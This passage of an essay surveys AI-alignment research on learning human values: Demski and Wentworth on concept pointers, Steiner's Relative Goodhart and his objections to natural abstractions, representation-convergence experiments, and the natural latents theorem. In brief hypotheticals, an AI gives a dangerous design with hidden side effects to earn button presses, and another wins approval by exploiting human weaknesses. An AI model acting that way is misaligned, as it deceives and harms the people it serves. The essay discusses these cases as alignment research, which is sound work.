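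Demski and Wentworth disagreed about where the map should come from. Demski argued against imposing a general method from outside, because people have preferences about how to carry their values into a new picture of the world. An AI convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese could make plans that its user has good reason to distrust, even if it knew her utility function perfectly. Demski therefore wanted the AI to learn both what people want and which beliefs and changes of concept they would endorse.

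Wentworth expected a general method to exist, as long as it could report failure. Given "ghost", it should return an error instead of a wrong answer. If natural abstractions work as he thinks, such errors would be rare, although he agreed with Demski that there is no obviously correct way to handle the rest. An error report would be a useful safeguard for "tree", but Steiner worries that the method would find several matches for "human values". An AI that reported an error only when it found no match would then use whichever match it found first.

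Other commenters thought language might make the search unnecessary. One argued that an advanced AI would understand English well enough to find the right concept from a sentence. Another, writing after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, observed that such a system correctly interprets a request for the butter as meaning the butter on the table. This is good evidence that an AI can learn everyday human concepts, but weaker evidence that any intelligent system would arrive at them independently, since these models learned from text that people wrote.

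Wentworth replied to the first commenter that understanding a request is not enough. Suppose training has taught an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand perfectly well that she means a safe generator and still give her a design with dangerous side effects that she won't notice until after she has pressed the button, because its goal is button presses.

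## 2021–2026: many models of one person and too many natural abstractions

In a 2021 series of posts on Goodhart's law, ending with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner worked out what an AI could aim at if people have no True Values. The usual worry, that an AI's learned proxy will diverge from what people value, depends on there being a correct set of values. Steiner calls this picture Absolute Goodhart. In his replacement, Relative Goodhart, we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. A world that an AI has made extremely good by one reading of human values is often bad by other readings.

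His example is a reluctant addict who, like the woman scrolling through her phone, fits two models. In the first he wants heroin, and in the second he doesn't want it but has a compulsion to take it. In both he wants food, a home and less pain, so an AI can do a lot for him without choosing between them. The choice matters when the AI optimizes hard for what he wants, because an endless supply of heroin is ideal under the first model and a disaster under the second.

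Steiner thinks the AI should choose between models in a way that respects people's meta-preferences, which include preferences about how others model them. The addict might want people to go by what he says when he is sober. An AI behaves badly if it ignores such wishes, if it settles conflicts between models in a way people dislike, or if it pushes the world into states where it no longer makes sense to describe humans as having preferences.

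This is circular, because the AI needs a model of the addict before it can learn how he wants to be modelled. Steiner accepts the circularity and thinks our wish to be modelled in a particular way needs no deep justification. That seems reasonable, since people also use their own judgement to correct their judgement. But the AI will interpret the addict's request to go by his words in a way that confirms the model it already has, so the result depends on where it starts. If it starts by going by his actions, it will treat the request as one more excuse, while if it starts by going by his words, it will accept it. Steiner lists as unsolved the related question of how simple an AI's starting state can be if it is still to learn that humans are what it should learn about.

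Steiner also wouldn't trust his own evaluation of a situation chosen to make that evaluation strange. He would want a trustworthy AI to look at such situations and avoid them. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want AI to invent new technology.

### Too many candidates

In December 2022 Steiner applied the same idea to natural abstractions, the concepts that many kinds of learner would share. If "human values" is one of them, designers only need to point a capable AI at its own version of that concept. Steiner worried that "human values" could match too many natural abstractions, whereas the more obvious worry is that it matches none. People have many ways of talking about each other, and they call several different things "human values" in different contexts. If any of these is natural, nearly all of them plausibly are, and they may even form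 a continuum.

The structure of the world would then do "most of the work for us rather than almost all of the work", and carefully chosen examples would have to narrow down the remaining candidates. Picking one of N equally likely candidates takes only log₂ N bits of information, which is about 10 bits for a thousand candidates and 20 for a million. But an example helps only if the candidates classify it differently. Concepts that all deserve the name "human values" will classify murder and most other familiar cases the same way and differ on strange cases, which people are least sure how to label.

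One reader replied that natural abstractions only need to work for a narrow technical task. The AI would have to understand what it means to leave no weird side effects, avoid optimising the world strongly, and shut down safely when it finished. The reader added that more ambitious forms of alignment would become much more feasible if people could later run human minds on computers. A narrow task does make the problem easier, because different readings of human values can agree about a small job. But the AI would still need to know something about human values, since which side effects count as weird depends partly on what people care about.

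Another reply argued that some abstractions are more natural than others, meaning that efficient learning algorithms favour them more strongly. An AI would therefore tend to use the most natural concept in the "human values" cluster. The writer guessed that this would be a minimal set of latent variables behind the "ideal values" that well-informed people would be happy for a powerful system to optimise, rather than those values themselves. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, because the AI would learn a different concept from the one people want it to optimise. The objection seems right, because naturalness predicts which concept is easiest for the AI to learn, and that may not be the one people want.

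Defenders of natural abstractions also deny that there is a continuum. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a sceptical post, describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the rim white and the middle black. Both programs have the same view of the grid and the same length limit, but the first will probably form the concept "top half" and the second the concept "rim". A defender replied in the comments that weak or narrow systems use different subsets of one discrete set of natural abstractions, while highly capable systems can use nearly all of them. Another commenter added that if both programs played on one board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

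A discrete set of natural abstractions would help with pointing, as Wentworth had argued, but it would still leave more than one candidate. A very capable AI that could use nearly all the natural abstractions would also have nearly all the natural versions of "human values".

The question of a continuum came up again in 2025, when Steiner commented on whether concepts divide into real ones, such as the trees on Earth, and purely abstract ones. He suggested thinking of a network whose links lead from each concept to more detailed versions of it. A concept seems real if it lies near the edge, with few links leading further out. A defender of the sharp division agreed that adding details to an abstract genetic algorithm could eventually make it match evolution on Earth, but doubted that the concepts along the way would blur the division, since each would probably apply in many places, in exactly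 one, or nowhere. Steiner found the question interesting but didn't expect the answer to help much with getting an AI to try to do good things.

### Stopping at the first solution

Steiner's second objection in December 2022 was that real learners may never find many of the useful abstractions. He called neural networks and humans "lazy" because they tend to stop searching once they have a solution that works.

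In a neural network this can happen through gradient starvation. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error, and the adjustments shrink as the error does. With a common measure of error, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is how strongly the network favours the right answer, every adjustment contains the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ). At the start m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Suppose the network learns to recognise dogs by their fur and m rises to 5. The factor is now about 0.0067, so the push to learn the dog's outline is about 75 times weaker than at the start, even if the outline is just as informative as the fur.

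The abstractions a network learns can therefore depend heavily on its initial conditions. Engineers can encourage it to explore, but a network that finds a better solution often forgets the old one. Steiner noted that laziness has advantages too, because it saves effort and may keep a network away from strange solutions that nobody wants.

The two objections make each other worse. If there are many natural versions of "human values" and each learner finds only some of them, an AI may learn several that its designers don't have and miss the one the designers mean.

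Steiner wondered whether he was attacking a strawman. Some abstractions may be vital, in that certain tasks are impossible without them, and training always pushes a network to learn those. But he expected the vital ones to be things like "discrete object", not "human values". One commenter proposed an intermediate definition, in which natural abstractions are the ones that systems converge on under local selection pressures. Local selection improves a system in small steps, as evolution and neural network training do. The definition accounts for laziness by excluding useful structures that such a search can't reach.

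A later comment on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, roughly estimates what local search can find. If a solution has 1,000 parts and none of them helps until all are in place, training takes something like e¹⁰⁰⁰ᶜ steps, where c depends on the method. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, training takes only about e⁵⁰ᶜ steps. The commenter had not worked this out carefully, but it suggests that it is better to ask whether each step towards learning a concept already improves predictions than whether the concept is useful.

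### What separately trained networks have in common

Recent experiments bear on both objections. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested it on 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images and texts and measured how much similarity remained.

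The correction reduced the correlation between the language models' capability and similarity in overall geometry from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured only by whether two networks gave an item the same nearest neighbours. As capability rose, the networks became more alike in which items they placed close together, though not in the exact distances between them.

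You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they joined all the items with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also tended to grow with capability after the correction, but it weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match.

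These results favour Wentworth and count against a strong version of the laziness objection, since networks trained on pictures and on text have little in common at the start. They don't answer the first objection, because two readings of human values could give the same answers about which of a thousand ordinary scenes resemble each other and still conflict over a new technology.

Other researchers look for individual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained such autoencoders on one language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared. This finding fits Steiner's first objection better than his point about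 initial conditions, because the language model stayed the same and there was more than one useful way to describe it.

Researchers can also train the tool to find a common description. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one set of features for four language models of about a billion parameters each, all from different developers. On average, the shared features accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the models' activity, compared with 83.1% for autoencoders made separately for each model. The researchers could then freeze the features and fit a new model to them with little loss.

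Descriptions of features that were clear in one model mostly held in the others, but the models used the features differently. Scores for how a feature relates to a model's input and output correlated between models at only 0.52 and 0.48 on average. Because the training rewarded sharing, we can't tell from the experiment whether each network would learn these features without that reward. The results make it more plausible that an engineer could find a human concept in several AIs, but each AI might act on it differently.

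*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that a language model represents six categories from moral psychology as separate directions in its internal activity. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.22 to 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so they share a component but are not a single "moral" feature. This fits Steiner's expectation of several moral concepts, but the categories are different concerns, such as fairness and loyalty, that one person can have at once, while the problem he raises is about rival accounts of what that person wants.

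### When two models must share a concept

Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous, and in 2023 Steiner criticised the account of language learning in Quine's *Word and Object*. In that account, a baby learns to say "mama" because its parents reward similar sounds. Steiner recognised this as supervised learning and complained that Quine said little about what children learn without rewards or labels, even though Quine's later arguments about which concepts are similar or simple depend on how people learn them. Steiner also rejected Quine's picture of thought as sentences governed by logical rules. A child who has already sorted much of the world before hearing a word has fewer meanings to choose from, so Steiner can doubt that "human values" has a unique meaning without thinking that every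 word is equally ambiguous.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when two models with the same predictions must share a variable. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable Λ that explains how the parts are connected. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
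- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

For example, you can tell the colour of a bicycle from any of several small patches of a photograph. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, because Bob's must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and that includes Alice's latent. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines hers.

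The theorem also holds when the two conditions are only approximately true. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a woman who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median, and then does the same again. The two medians nearly always agree. Someone who knew the coin's bias would have only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

A newer result extends the theorem to "stochastic" natural latents, a looser kind that only requires each part to give as good an estimate of Λ as both parts together. Whenever such a latent exists, a strict one also exists with comparable error. Wentworth and Lorell's proof of this failed in 2025, and a year later they added a new one to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

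Any two natural latents over the same parts of the world contain the same information, which limits Steiner's "too many" objection. Rival natural versions of "human values" would have to concern different parts of the world. That is possible, since Steiner had said that people use the different versions in different contexts.

But the theorem gives no way to choose between descriptions of the addict. Suppose both models contain the strength of his craving and the strength of his resolve to quit. Each model can be translated perfectly into the other, yet one treats the craving as what he wants and the other treats the resolve as what he wants. Wentworth and Lorell have a strong answer to the fear that an AI's concepts will be untranslatable, but Steiner is asking which of the translated variables the AI should serve.

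The redundancy condition also excludes some things people care about, such as the happiness of Wentworth's missing person. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that ordinary observations often don't come close to determining such things. The guarantee also generally requires the two models to make almost exactly the same predictions, although a variant of the theorem relaxes this. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" to whether such models must be translatable, and Wentworth also regards them as a starting point that needs more work.

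### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

Another comment on *The Plan* argued that "love" and "humour" may be natural for humans but less so for AIs, because they depend on how human minds work. Steiner had written a parable about a concept like this, *Humans aren't fleeb* (2024), in which squid-like aliens called the People argue about what makes a creature "fleeb". They agree that a fleeb creature has memories, emotions and choices, but on reflection they require these to work much as their own do. For instance, touch memories should be inaccessible to abstract reasoning, perhaps because they are spread through the limbs. Fully fleeb creatures should also have emotions such as the feeling that their working memory is full.

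When the People discover humans, a few philosophers want to give them full rights immediately. Others answer that humans produce clever text but are too different from the People. A pet cuttlefish is worse at solving problems, but its mind is more like the People's.

We can understand "fleeb" from the People's description, so a concept can depend on one kind of mind and still be learnable by another. But humans would have had little reason to invent it, and nothing in the oceans would make the People wrong if they drew its boundary elsewhere. The parable seems aimed at confident talk about whether other minds are conscious, but it raises the same difficulty for "human values".

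In a 2025 comment, Steiner wrote that ethics "isn't science, it doesn't 'hit back' when the AI is wrong". An AI with a bad theory of trees will make bad predictions about trees, but one that mistakes a systematic human weakness for something people value may win their approval by exploiting that weakness. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone, so catching AIs that scheme would not solve the problem.

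He still thought an AI could be better or worse at moral judgement. He compared it to umpiring in baseball, which takes skill even though people made up the game. But the skill is hard to test. Physicists agree enough to judge most of an AI's work on string theory, but good work there would be little evidence of how the AI handles questions on which people are inconsistent or disagree.
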